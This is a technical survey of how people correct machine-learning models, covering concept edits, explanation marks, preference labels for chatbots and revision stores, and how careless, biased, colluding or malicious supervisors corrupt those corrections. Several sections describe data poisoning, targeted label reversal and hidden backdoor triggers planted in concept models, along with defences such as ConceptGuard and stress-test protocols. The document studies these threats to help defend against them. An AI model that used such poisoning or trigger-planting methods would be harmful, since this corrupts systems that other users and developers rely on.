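# Making human correction of AI models robust to mistaken or malicious supervisors

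## How people correct a model, and how their corrections go wrong

Machine-learning models learn their behaviour from data, and some of what they learn is wrong. An image classifier may grade a knee x-ray by a smudge on the film, and a chatbot may name as president someone who left office years ago. The usual remedy is human correction, in which a person looks at what the model did and supplies an input (a changed value, a mark, a rating or a sentence) meant to change what the model believes, prefers or does. Companies collect these corrections from annotators, outside experts, their own developers and users who press a thumbs-up button. All of these people are called "supervisors" here, and an "annotator" is a supervisor paid to label or compare a model's outputs.

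Supervisors get tired, believe false things, want their own side to win and, in a few cases, want to do harm. Training software still treats their input as data. Researchers who paid strangers online to label pictures and text faced this problem well before today's chatbots, and developed statistical methods for spotting unreliable workers and combining conflicting labels. Whether those methods also protect an AI system under human oversight depends on how a correction enters the model and how the supervisor has gone wrong.

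### Overwriting a concept

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) puts a layer of named concepts between an image classifier's input and its answer, so a radiologist can dispute the intermediate values, which she can't do with an ordinary classifier. The model computes a list of concept values from the x-ray, c = g(x), and then computes the severity of arthritis from that list alone, y = f(c). One value stands for bone spurs, another for narrowing of the joint space. Suppose the value for bone spurs is high, but the radiologist can see that the supposed spur is an imaging artifact. She overwrites the value, f runs again on the edited list, and the severity score changes. Researchers call this a concept intervention.

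The edit works only if the model computes its answer from the list of concepts alone, not directly from the x-ray. If a model predicts concepts alongside its answer, the radiologist can overwrite a concept, but the answer won't change. Each value must also represent the concept it is named after. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested this by raising the values of the concepts present in each picture, then repeating the test with the names shuffled among the values. The benefit depended on the names matching the values. In a smaller demonstration in the same paper, setting a single wrong concept to zero corrected the prediction. Medical examples remain standard. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the concept is whether a skin lesion shows streaks and the answer is the probability of melanoma.

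When Koh's radiologist corrects the model on one x-ray, the model can still make the same mistake on the next. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2024) adds a memory that stores each correction with an internal encoding of the image that prompted it. When the encoding of a new image is within a set distance of a stored one, the software reapplies the old correction without asking anyone.

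### Marking an explanation as wrong

A model can also reach the right answer for a bad reason. Photographs of skin lesions sometimes show a coloured patch beside the lesion, and a model can learn to base its diagnosis on the patch. The diagnosis may still be correct, so the supervisor has to be able to see the model's reason and correct that instead.

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure as a loop of four steps. In Select, the software picks an example. In Explain, it returns a prediction and a heat map of the pixels that contributed most to it. In Obtain, a person marks the part of the image that should not have mattered, in this case the coloured patch. In Revise, further training uses the mark to change the model. The loop repeats until the budget runs out or the model is good enough.

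A common way to revise is to add a second penalty to the training objective:

total loss = prediction error + λ × explanation error

The explanation error is the sum of the squared heat-map values inside the region that the person marked, and λ sets its weight relative to answering correctly. Training reduces this error by making the model less sensitive to the marked pixels, and it would do the same if the person had marked the lesion. Another method keeps the objective unchanged and adds copies of the image with the patch removed to the training data.

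People can give the same kind of feedback on text. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes EluciDebug, an email sorter that shows its user which words push a message towards "work" or "personal". With an ordinary sorter, the user could only relabel a colleague's message about baseball as personal. EluciDebug also lets her change the weight of individual words, which affects every later message containing them.

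### Comparing and rating answers

Chatbots mostly learn from judgments about whole answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. Someone asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", and another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. The person prefers the second answer, and that choice is a preference label.

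To learn from such choices, developers need a link between clicks and scores. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is a hidden score for how good answer A is. If the two scores are equal, the formula gives each answer an even chance of being chosen. A lead of one point gives the better answer a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of each player's chance of winning. In that study, contractors compared pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a program playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot.

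A reward model is a network that outputs the score r. Developers usually make one from a language model by replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and they train it until the formula gives high probability to the choices people made. The reward model then scores thousands of new answers in place of the annotators. A second round of training moves the chatbot towards answers with high scores while penalising it for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. A label therefore affects the chatbot indirectly, through a reward model that generalises from it to answers no person rated.

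In *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) removed the separate scorer by showing that the chatbot's own probabilities can take its place. An answer's implied score is a constant times the logarithm of a ratio: the chatbot's current probability of producing the answer divided by a frozen reference copy's probability of producing it. Training on a preference pair raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. This is much simpler to run, but developers lose a component they could have inspected separately before using it to train the chatbot.

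Under both methods, a label changes the model's scores more strongly the more it contradicts them. If Ramaphosa already leads Zuma by three points, a label that agrees has a strength of about 0.05, while one that disagrees has a strength of about 0.95. This is desirable when the label is right, because the model has most to learn where it is most wrong. But it also means that one mistaken click on an easy question can affect the scores as much as about twenty correct ones.

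Pairs are expensive to collect, and users seldom volunteer them. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) instead trains on single ratings, a thumbs up or a thumbs down for one answer. The method draws on the work of psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. In KTO, the reference point is the average implied score of everything the chatbot might have answered. Training moves the rated answer's score above that point for a thumbs up and below it for a thumbs down. The curve that converts scores into gains and losses flattens at both ends, so a rating that strongly contradicts the model changes it less than it would under DPO. Developers can weight the two ratings separately to count complaints more heavily than praise, or the reverse.

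In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which messages users of Meta's chatbot would mark with a heart. Users do this for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers labelled every message without a heart as zero, so even users who never give hearts supply labels.

### Writing the correction into a memory

*Revision Transformers* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that corrects a language model's answers without changing its weights. Users write, extend and delete sentences in a separate store. A second language model turns the user's question and each stored sentence into vectors, and the software measures how similar they are. If the closest sentence passes a similarity threshold, the software places it before the question, and the main model answers using both. If no sentence passes, the system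 tells the user so and invites a correction.

In one case, the unrevised model answered no when asked whether aircraft pollute the environment. Adding the stored sentence "Aircrafts pollute the environment" before the question changed the answer to yes. When the same sentence preceded a question about the fastest way to New York, the model still recommended flying.

Corrections kept in a store that the software searches are the easiest kind to audit, because anyone with access can read the entries and delete a bad one. They are also easy to abuse. Friedrich and colleagues consider what happens if someone reverses the meaning of an entry. The software matches entries by topic, so it would retrieve a sentence denying that aircraft pollute just as reliably as one saying that they do. The researchers name malicious users as a danger but leave detecting them to other research.

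### Five kinds of bad supervision

Bad input is common once a system is open to the public. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers examine conversations between the public and BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta. The crowdworkers judged 31% of the human messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate.

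It makes sense to sort bad supervision by its observable effects, because developers can see what people answered, who answered alike and how answers changed after a check, but they can't see people's motives.

| Kind | Are the errors independent of other people's? | Do they follow a pattern? | Does the person adapt to checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random carelessness | Mostly | Little or none | No |
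| Consistent misconception | Not if others share the belief | Yes, the same mistake on the same sort of question | No, the person answers in good faith |
| Strategic exaggeration | No, they depend on what others will probably answer | Yes, always towards one outcome | Yes, to the rule for combining answers |
| Targeted malice | Often, if the attacker works alone | Yes, but only around the target | Yes |
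| Collusion | No, by arrangement | Yes, across accounts | Yes, as a group |

Accidental errors, such as an annotator hitting "Zuma" by mistake, are the easiest to correct. Asking several people and taking the majority answer removes most of them, because colleagues are unlikely to slip on the same question. Christiano and colleagues allow for slips in the formula, by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time no matter how far apart the two clips are. Under the plain formula, a click for a clip that the model scores six points below the other pushes the scores with a strength of nearly 1. With the allowance, the strength falls to about 0.04, because a random slip has become the likelier explanation. Lazy annotators, however, can make errors that follow a pattern. Ju and colleagues simulate a "lazy troll" who adds noise to the labels and a "safe troll" who marks every message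 as safe. The safe troll may be no more hostile than the lazy one, but a defence would have to look for an annotator who always gives the same answer.

Someone who sincerely believes that Zuma is still in office will choose him every time, so asking that person again won't help. If the belief is widespread, asking more people won't help either. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, includes a simulated teacher with a consistent bias of this kind. The teacher is short-sighted and gives more weight to the end of a clip than to its beginning. Han and colleagues found a shared bias among real users, who rarely react warmly when a chatbot refuses a request, even if it ought to refuse. As a result, the reward model sometimes gave proper refusals lower scores. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on a separate safety score to counteract the bias.

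*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) distinguishes problems caused by individual bad supervisors from weaknesses that everyone has. The survey classes data poisoning by individual evaluators as tractable, given better selection and quality control, but classes people's susceptibility to being misled as fundamental. Crowdsourcing methods mostly address the tractable problems.

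A preference label has no field for strength, so annotators exaggerate by being falsely consistent. Suppose an annotator mildly prefers short answers and would honestly choose the shorter one in 73% of comparisons, which corresponds to a one-point lead in reward. If she chooses it every time, the fitted lead becomes far larger, and her mild taste can outweigh strong preferences that other people reported honestly. A checker could hardly prove any single label false. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a problem of incentives and distinguishes it from research on corrupted data, which assumes that an adversary has tampered with some fraction of the samples. The annotator in the paper has a legitimate preference and misreports it because doing so benefits her.

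A malicious supervisor may simply want the model to learn something false or harmful. Among the users that Ju and colleagues simulate, the closest to this is the "gaslight troll", who submits only harmful messages, worded to be hard for a filter to recognise, and labels each one safe. They also note that trolls tend to be repeat offenders, so a person's whole record is better evidence than any single label. But a patient attacker can build up an excellent record, and pass tests with known answers, by labelling accurately on every topic except the one they want the model to get wrong.

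Collusion undermines the usual remedy of judging annotators by how often they agree with each other. If ten accounts all choose the same wrong answer and four honest annotators do not, the majority is wrong, and this method will rate the ten accounts as more reliable. One person may own all ten. Annotators who each paste in the same chatbot's answers will agree just as closely without colluding. Each account can look ordinary on its own, so a defence has to look for collusion in patterns across accounts, such as the same rare mistakes or bursts of activity at the same hour.

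### Reach

How much a bad correction matters also depends on its reach, or how much of the model's behaviour one person can change. Reach varies greatly between routes of correction and has little to do with the person's intentions.

In the original design, a radiologist who overwrites a concept affects one patient's score. Steinmann and colleagues store the edit in a memory and apply it to every later image that is similar enough. They warn that a malicious user could distort the model's future outputs by planting wrong edits there. A sentence in a revision store affects everyone who shares the store. Friedrich and colleagues imagine both a hub where people build a model's values together and a private store for each user, which would confine a bad entry to the person who wrote it.

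An annotator's influence depends on how many other labels there are and how heavily each is weighted. Christiano and colleagues trained reward models for some simulated robots on 700 human comparisons, so a single contractor could supply a large share of a model's training data. On a public chatbot, heart reactions were so rare that Han and colleagues raised their share of the training data from about 0.1% to 10%, in a set of one million examples. This gave users who pressed the heart button roughly a hundred times the weight that their share of the traffic would have given them, and anyone with an account can press it.

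Of the people who correct a model, developers have the widest influence. In the same project, one number set how much the predicted hearts counted relative to helpfulness and safety. The team tried 0, 0.1 and 0.3, and going from 0.1 to 0.3 tripled the weight on the behavior of every user in the data. The similarity threshold in a revision store and the λ in an explanation penalty are settings of the same kind. An honest mistake in one of these settings can do more harm than a determined troll, and companies' checks on annotators do not usually cover the person who edits the configuration file.

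### The supervisor who is always right

Early research on interactive learning mostly assumed that people's corrections were right. Koh and colleagues simulated interventions by replacing wrong concept values with the true ones from the dataset, so their simulated radiologist never made a mistake. Christiano and colleagues used real contractors, but they also ran experiments with a synthetic judge that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. *B-Pref* lists several projects that evaluated their methods with a similarly ideal teacher. Friedrich and colleagues note in their typology that previous research on explanation feedback had concentrated on correct feedback, and they then test faulty feedback themselves. In 2024, Steinmann and colleagues still made this assumption, which they list as a limitation and describe as common in work on concept bottlenecks and interactive learning.

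Accepting every correction was partly a convenience in the laboratory and partly a considered view about how to treat users. Teso and colleagues report a set of design principles from the research behind EluciDebug, an email sorter that users correct by changing the weights it gives to words. One principle is to always honour feedback, because people who see their corrections ignored may stop giving any. That is good advice for an email sorter, because the person correcting it is also the person whose mail it sorts. If she wants baseball filed under work, nobody else is in a position to call that an error, and if she makes a mistake, it affects only her until she changes the weights back. A chatbot has many users, so honouring every correction would let one person's mistakes or aims affect the answers that everyone else receives.

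## Testing what wrong corrections do to a model's concepts

A developer can test how much harm bad corrections do by deliberately giving a model known amounts of wrong corrections, then comparing it with one model that received good corrections and another that received none. The model without corrections is easy to leave out, but the developer needs it because some systems improve for reasons unrelated to what the supervisor told them.

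### Marks that mean nothing

Friedrich and colleagues ran a test of this kind on six methods that learn from marked explanations. They used small pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, and added a grey square to a corner of every training picture. The square's shade indicated the right answer in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures, so a model that had learned to rely on it did badly. Without feedback, accuracy was 79% on digits and 58% on clothing, compared with 99% and 89% for models that were never shown a square.

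Software, rather than a person, generated the feedback, which was a mask marking a region of the picture. For most of the methods, a correct mask covered the whole square and an incomplete mask covered its top half. An arbitrary mask covered a small rectangle at the middle of the top or bottom edge, touching neither the square nor the object. The table gives the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the model that received no feedback.

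| Method | Digits: correct | Digits: incomplete | Digits: arbitrary | Clothing: correct | Clothing: incomplete | Clothing: arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR (penalises sensitivity to marked pixels) | +19.9 | +19.6 | +3.3 | +31.1 | +24.2 | +1.4 |
| RRR-G (same penalty, coarser heat map) | +18.5 | +9.5 | −4.2 | +20.3 | +12.4 | +7.9 |
| RBR (same penalty, from second derivatives) | +20.2 | +17.2 | −22.1 | +29.3 | +16.0 | −37.3 |
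| CDEP (penalises the marked region's total contribution) | +18.2 | +17.9 | +17.8 | +18.4 | +16.8 | +12.2 |
| HINT (rewards use of the marked object) | +17.7 | +17.7 | +4.1 | −0.1 | +21.0 | −3.2 |
| Counterexamples (adds copies with marked pixels randomised) | +20.0 | +6.7 | +0.3 | +29.4 | +3.4 | −1.2 |

Friedrich and colleagues conclude that incomplete masks work nearly as well as correct ones. That is fair for digits, where four of the six methods lost three points or less, but too generous for clothing, where RBR lost 13 points and the counterexample method lost 26. The counterexample method does worse because the copies it adds still contain the lower half of the square. On clothing, HINT gained nothing from correct masks but 21 points from incomplete ones, which is hard to explain if the method works as intended.

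The methods differed much more under the arbitrary masks. RBR lost 22 points on digits and 37 on clothing, which left it at about 21% on a task with ten classes. The researchers presume that training collapsed. They had already found RBR difficult to tune, and had to clip its penalty to keep training stable. With a method like this, a bored annotator who marks random spots could do as much damage as a hostile one.

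CDEP gained 17.8 points on digits and 12 on clothing from the same meaningless masks. With correct masks it gained 18.2 points on digits, so almost none of the benefit there came from what the supervisor marked. CDEP therefore fails the test, though a tester looking only for damage would pass it and might call it the most robust of the six. Perhaps the penalty makes it harder for the model to rely on any small patch, wherever the mask is. Whatever the cause, a company that used CDEP with careful annotators would see good results and wrongly credit the annotators. Those results would give it no reason to expect the next correction to work if the fault were of a kind that this side effect doesn't fix.

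These meaningless masks were a milder test than malicious ones would be. Someone who wanted to break the model would mark the digit itself, which Friedrich and colleagues didn't try. They found that RRR needed correct masks for only a few dozen of the 60,000 training pictures to overcome the square's effect. That is normally an advantage, but a few dozen wrong masks might then be enough to influence the model too.

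A model's reasons can also change without the change showing in its accuracy. On the skin-lesion photographs with coloured patches, none of the six methods improved test accuracy, but RRR-G cut the highlighted share of the patch area from 35% to 1%. That measurement used the same kind of heat map that RRR-G trains on. With LIME, a different explanation technique, the share fell from 64% to 35%. Testers should therefore check explanations with a technique that the training didn't use.

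Experiments can't cover every wrong mark that a person might make. For a simpler kind of explanation, Sabato (2022), in *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback*, proves a limit on the damage. The program classifies items one at a time and justifies each answer by pointing to an earlier item. When it calls a dolphin a fish because a halibut was a fish, the teacher gives the right label and a feature that separates the two, such as "has gills". Suppose that m groups are enough to describe the true categories, and that at most k exchanges break the rules, through a teacher's error or a truly exceptional item. Then the program makes at most

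m(m − 1) + mk

mistakes, even if an adversary chooses the order of the items. With ten groups, that is 90 mistakes for a perfect teacher and 140 for one who gives five wrong replies. The program achieves this by deleting suspicious rules. Each valid correction adds one condition to a rule, and a sound rule never needs as many as m conditions, so a rule that grows that long must have an exception somewhere in its history. An earlier algorithm had a bound that grew with the square of k. The proof depends on features that are plainly true or false of an item, and a heat map over pixels offers nothing so tidy.

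### Random errors in concept labels

Concept bottleneck models compute their answer from a list of named concepts. Annotators label these concepts in the training data, and an expert may later overwrite the values that the model predicts for them. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) injected errors into both the labels and the expert's corrections.

Their main dataset has photographs of 200 bird species, with about 6,000 photographs for training and 112 yes-or-no concepts such as "grey back". They flipped each concept label independently with a fixed probability and changed species labels at the same rate. When they tested the two kinds of error separately, the concept errors caused nearly all of the damage.

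| Labels flipped | Species accuracy | Average concept accuracy | Species accuracy after correcting every concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 57.7% | 93.8% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 50.3% | 91.6% | 95.7% |
| 30% | 23.3% | 89.1% | 89.4% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 85.4% | 53.1% |

The model was more robust on a second dataset, of 50 kinds of animal. Its accuracy fell from 86% to 82% at 20% noise, and to 42% at 40% noise.

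Someone monitoring only the average concept accuracy would have missed most of this damage, because the average fell only from 96.5% to 85.4% while species accuracy fell to almost zero. The losses were concentrated in the roughly 23% of concepts that lost more accuracy than the mean, which Park and colleagues call susceptible. At 40% noise, accuracy was 39.6% on the susceptible concepts, worse than a coin toss, and still 98.6% on the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the answer were all susceptible.

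Rarity may explain part of the split. Suppose 300 of 6,000 training pictures show a certain trait. Flipping 40% of the labels leaves 180 of those 300 marked as having it and wrongly marks 2,280 of the other 5,700, so only about 7% of the pictures marked with the trait show it. If half of all the birds had the trait, 60% of the marked pictures would still show it. This matters because rare traits are often the ones that distinguish similar species.

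The last column of the table, which shows accuracy after an expert has corrected every concept, matters most for human oversight. A model trained on clean labels then answers correctly 99.8% of the time. At 40% noise the figure is 53.1%, which is worse than the clean model achieves without any corrections. Correcting the concepts fixes the inputs to the final layer but not its weights, which were also learned from noisy labels. For Le Conte's sparrow, "grey back" had lost most of its weight, and irrelevant concepts had gained some.

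Park and colleagues also imitated a mistaken expert by overwriting randomly chosen concepts with wrong values. A few such mistakes reduced performance only slightly in models trained on clean labels, but markedly more in models trained on noisy labels. Careless labelling therefore makes a model less tolerant of an expert's later mistakes, and a company that tests wrong edits on a research model trained on clean labels will overestimate how well a released model trained on noisy labels tolerates them.

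The results above come from training the concept layer and the answer layer separately. Training them together raises species accuracy at 40% noise from 4.0% to 50.1%, but concept accuracy drops to 57.3%. In joint training, the answer layer's training signal also changes the concept layer, so the concept values can come to carry whatever helps identify the species, regardless of their names. An expert who overwrites "grey back" in such a model may be changing a number that no longer represents a grey back.

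Consistent errors can go unnoticed in the same way. In a side experiment, Park and colleagues asked ChatGPT to label the concepts for each species. By their measure, its labels matched the human ones only 21.8% of the time, though later chatbots may well agree with people more often. The model trained on ChatGPT's labels still reached 68.5% species accuracy. The disagreement did little harm to accuracy, probably because every picture of a species received the same labels, and even false labels can distinguish species if they are consistent. The false labels would still mislead an expert who trusted the concept names.

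### Remedies

Park and colleagues' first remedy changes how the network trains. Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low error. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights whose error stays low even after the worst small change to them:

minimise over w the largest value of loss(w + ε), for all changes ε no larger than ρ

Here w stands for the weights and ρ for the size of change the developer wants the model to withstand. In a simplified two-layer model, Park and colleagues show that this method keeps weights and internal activations smaller, which limits how far the network adjusts to fit wrong labels. On the bird data, the method raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 54.2% at 20% noise, and from 4.0% to 5.0% at 40%. With no noise, it raised accuracy by 4.7 points, more than at either noise level. It seems to be a good way to train this kind of model in general, but only a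 weak defence against bad labels.

Their second remedy is to ask the expert first about the most doubtful concepts, those for which the model's prediction is closest to fifty-fifty. At 20% noise, five corrections to randomly chosen concepts raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 56.2%, while five corrections to the most doubtful ones raised it to 71.2%. Ten raised it to 82.0%, above what the clean model achieves alone. At 40% noise, ten corrections raised accuracy only to 10.7%, or 12.4% when combined with sharpness-aware training.

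That makes asking the expert about concepts the model is uncertain of the easiest real improvement here when noise is moderate. It assumes that the expert answers correctly, as the simulated expert always did, and that the model is uncertain where it is wrong. A model that has learned a consistent falsehood will be confident about it, so the software will put that concept at the bottom of the expert's list.

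*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts DPO, the method that trains chatbots directly on preference labels, to concept labels. For each picture, the software samples a guess from the model's own predictions. If the guess matches the annotator's label, nothing changes. If it differs, training treats the label as better than the guess, without assuming that the label is right. When the model gives the annotator's label a probability of p, ordinary training pushes the model toward that label with a strength of 1 − p, and the new method pushes with an average strength of (1 − p)².

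The paper proves that wrong labels distort these updates less than they distort ordinary ones. This proof is weaker evidence for the method than the experiments are, because the method shrinks every update, including those from right labels. When the model assigns a label 90% probability, the strength of the update falls from 0.1 to 0.01, but when it assigns a label 10% probability, the strength falls only from 0.9 to 0.81. Labels that contradict the model therefore count for more, relative to labels that agree with it, than they do under ordinary updates.

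In one experiment, Penaloza and colleagues imitated an annotator who confuses related concepts, for instance by calling red wings brown. With errors in 40% of the concept groups, the new method's species accuracy fell only from 80.0% to 78.0%, while ordinary training reached 68.2%. The network could still learn from the species labels, which the experiments assume are all correct, because these models train both layers together. The method protected the concepts, which a supervisor would read and edit, much less well. Penaloza and colleagues measure them by the chance that the model scores a picture with the concept above a picture without it, where 0.5 is guesswork. This chance fell from 0.952 to 0.695, only slightly better than the 0.652 of ordinary training.

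Another experiment by Penaloza and colleagues is relevant to systems that learn from experts' edits. They trained a model on a quarter of the bird data, then updated it using only concept labels from the rest. Under the new method, the model did worse when it received labels for all the concepts than for half of them, apparently because its concept predictions drifted away from those its answer layer had learned to use. Tying each update to the previous version of the model fixed this. A test of corrections should therefore include a run with correct ones, since the update procedure can do harm even when supervisors make no mistakes.

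### Letting the expert say "probably"

All these experiments require annotators to answer yes or no. If a bird's tail is behind a branch, an honest annotator has to guess, and the system treats that guess the same as an answer the annotator is sure of. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Barker and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to let people state a probability instead.

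The first problem was that models trained on definite labels handled uncertain edits badly, even when the researchers simulated the uncertainty. Training on uncertain labels helped, but very vague labels made things worse. The annotators of the bird photographs had originally marked their confidence as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", and accuracy depended heavily on the number the researchers assigned to "probably".

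Collins and colleagues built an interface in which people drag bars to show how likely each option is, and recruited 89 online workers to label two birds each. Most workers were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that things they called 70% likely were true about 70% of the time, but a few were very poorly calibrated. As a group, they set small probabilities too low and large ones too high, probably because rounding to 0 or 100 saves effort. The study compared their answers with the typical labels for each species, which can be wrong for a particular photograph, so some apparent errors may have been accurate observations.

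When the researchers fed these judgments to the models, some edits corrected wrong answers and others made right answers wrong. The study deliberately included many pictures that the models found hard, so its results don't show how often either would happen in ordinary use. A probability scale still helps honest supervisors, because they can express uncertainty instead of inventing an answer, but it doesn't stop a dishonest supervisor from reporting 100%.

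### Errors aimed at a few concepts

Flipping labels independently is a convenient but rather gentle test, because a majority vote can remove many independent errors but not errors that all point the same way. The bird dataset has about 30 training pictures per species. If a trait is the same across a species, a majority vote over its 30 labels would cut a 40% error rate to about 14%, and a 20% error rate to nearly zero.

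Real labelling errors cluster in certain classes. Penaloza and colleagues cite an audit of the animal pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection, that found wrong labels on 12% of the pictures overall but on more than 90% in some classes. Park and colleagues tested two less random patterns of error. In one, errors spilled over to the next concept on the list, and in the other, they stayed within a related group such as wing colours. The losses were similar to those from random flips, but concept accuracy was slightly lower at high noise. However, both patterns still spread errors across the whole dataset.

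A biased or hostile supervisor would probably label nearly everything correctly but get a few chosen concepts wrong every time, and this case is untested. Reversing five concepts on all 30 pictures of one species would change 150 of the roughly 670,000 concept labels in the bird training set, or 0.02%. Since the model relies mostly on a handful of concepts to identify each species, this might be enough to make it fail on that species. Average concept accuracy would hardly change. Even if the model never recognised the species again, overall accuracy would drop by only about half a percentage point, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation between training runs.

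Researchers have also shown that someone who can alter the training data can plant a hidden trigger, a pattern of concept values that makes an otherwise normal model give an answer the attacker chose. *Guarding the Gate* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence called ConceptGuard, which groups concepts with similar names, trains a separate classifier on each group, and takes a majority vote. If the tampering stays within one group, the other classifiers can outvote the corrupted one.

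On the bird data, with four groups, ConceptGuard cut the success rate of one attack from 45% to 12% and that of a stronger one from 90% to 17%. Accuracy on normal pictures was about the same as without the defence. Lai and colleagues also offer a guarantee, which says that a trigger can't change the answer if it involves no more concepts than

(votes for the winning answer − votes for the runner-up) / 2

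With four classifiers, the lead is at most four votes, so the guarantee covers at most two trigger concepts. The attacks in the experiment used 20. With six groups, on the animal data, the guarantee covers at most three, and those attacks used 17. The good results were therefore measured well outside the range that the proof covers, and they aren't stable. Against one attack on the animal data, four groups gave no protection: the attack succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 48% without the defence. Five groups reduced that to 11%. Against the stronger attack, four groups worked well and five gave no protection. A developer who adopts this defence therefore has to test the exact grouping they plan to release.

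### A test to run before trusting concept edits

The test below needs a correctly supervised model and an unsupervised one for comparison. It should use the same training data and procedure, including any defence, as the model the developer intends to release. Each condition needs several runs with different random starting points. Friedrich and colleagues used five runs, and Park and colleagues used three.

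| Wrong input | Rate | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on irrelevant areas | Every marked example | Accuracy moves in either direction by more than the variation between runs |
| Marks covering half of the fault | Every marked example | Most of the benefit of full marks disappears |
| Marks on the object itself | 10, 100, then 1,000 examples | A few dozen marks cause a clear loss |
| Random flips of concept labels | 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% | Correcting every concept no longer restores the answer |
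| Swaps between related concepts | The same four rates | Answers hold up while concept accuracy collapses |
| Reversal of the five most influential concepts | One class at a time | The class fails and routine monitoring doesn't notice |
| Wrong edits by the expert | 1, 5 and 10 concepts per case, chosen at random and then by influence | One or two wrong edits often overturn a right answer |

The 10% and 20% rates are closest to the overall error rate in the ImageNet audit, and testing at 40% shows how the system breaks. For the reversal test, the tester should give the number of changed labels, because the percentage looks negligible. If experts can state probabilities, the tester should repeat the wrong edits at 60% and 100% confidence.

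For every condition, the tester should record accuracy for each class and each concept, and look at the worst ones before the averages. She should also record accuracy after correcting every concept, which is the most a perfect expert could achieve by editing. If the system learns from marked explanations, she should measure how much the model still relies on the marked area, using an explanation technique that wasn't used in training. She should set the acceptable loss for each condition before the first run, so that the results don't influence her choice.

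## Testing what wrong feedback does to a model's preferences

To find out what wrong preference labels did to a chatbot, a developer has to study the answers it gives afterwards, including answers to questions that no supervisor rated, because it has no list of named values she could check. Careless annotators make mistakes throughout the data, which lowers the quality of the chatbot's answers generally, so the damage shows up in an average over many questions. But people who coordinate their feedback push the model towards one answer on one subject. This hardly changes the average, so she will find the damage only by asking about that subject.

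### Random errors

Researchers usually test this by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a known share of pairs, then training a model on the result. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran an early version at Google, in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. A large reward model, treated as ground truth, labelled pairs of answers from a small language model. The researchers corrupted some of the labels and trained the small model on the resulting data with DPO. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and replying as an assistant. The win rate was how often the reward model scored the trained model's answer above an answer from the same model before training, so 50% means no improvement.

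When up to about 30% of labels were wrong, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped a little when 45% of labels were wrong, but did harm at 50%. Real data may have noise rates within this range, since Gao and colleagues cite an estimate that 19% to 37% of crowdworkers' preferences disagree with a reference such as an expert's judgment.

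Models tolerate so much noise because random errors partly cancel. Take a pair in which one answer is plainly better, and let p be the probability that the model gives to that answer being preferred. A correct label pushes p up with a strength of 1 − p, and a flipped label pushes it down with a strength of p. If a share ε of labels is flipped, the average push is

(1 − ε)(1 − p) − εp = 1 − ε − p

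This is positive until p reaches 1 − ε. With 20% of labels flipped, training settles at a probability of 80% for the better answer, and with 40% flipped it settles at 60%. These probabilities are lower than they should be, but the model still ranks the two answers correctly. Most pairs get only one label, so the correct labels that outweigh a flipped one have to come from similar pairs. A subject with few labels may not have enough correct ones to do this.

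The same arithmetic explains why the harm accelerates as noise increases. For a model that starts undecided, flipped labels multiply the average push by 1 − 2ε. Raising the noise from 10% to 20% cuts this factor from 0.8 to 0.6, but raising it from 40% to 45% halves it. For close comparisons, the number of labels needed to reach the same certainty grows roughly with 1/(1 − 2ε)², so 20% noise requires about 3 times as many labels as no noise, and 40% requires 25 times as many. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version of DPO that divides by 1 − 2ε to correct for this shrinkage. At 50% noise the divisor is zero, and the model can learn nothing from the labels.

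Reward models show the same pattern, but the usual check, accuracy at picking the preferred answer, misses it. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two reward models on data with some labels randomly swapped. The average gap between their scores for preferred and rejected answers halved when 16% of labels were swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. Swapped labels shrink the gap between two scores long before they reverse it, and accuracy falls only when the gap reverses. With 10% of labels swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, which few audits would notice.

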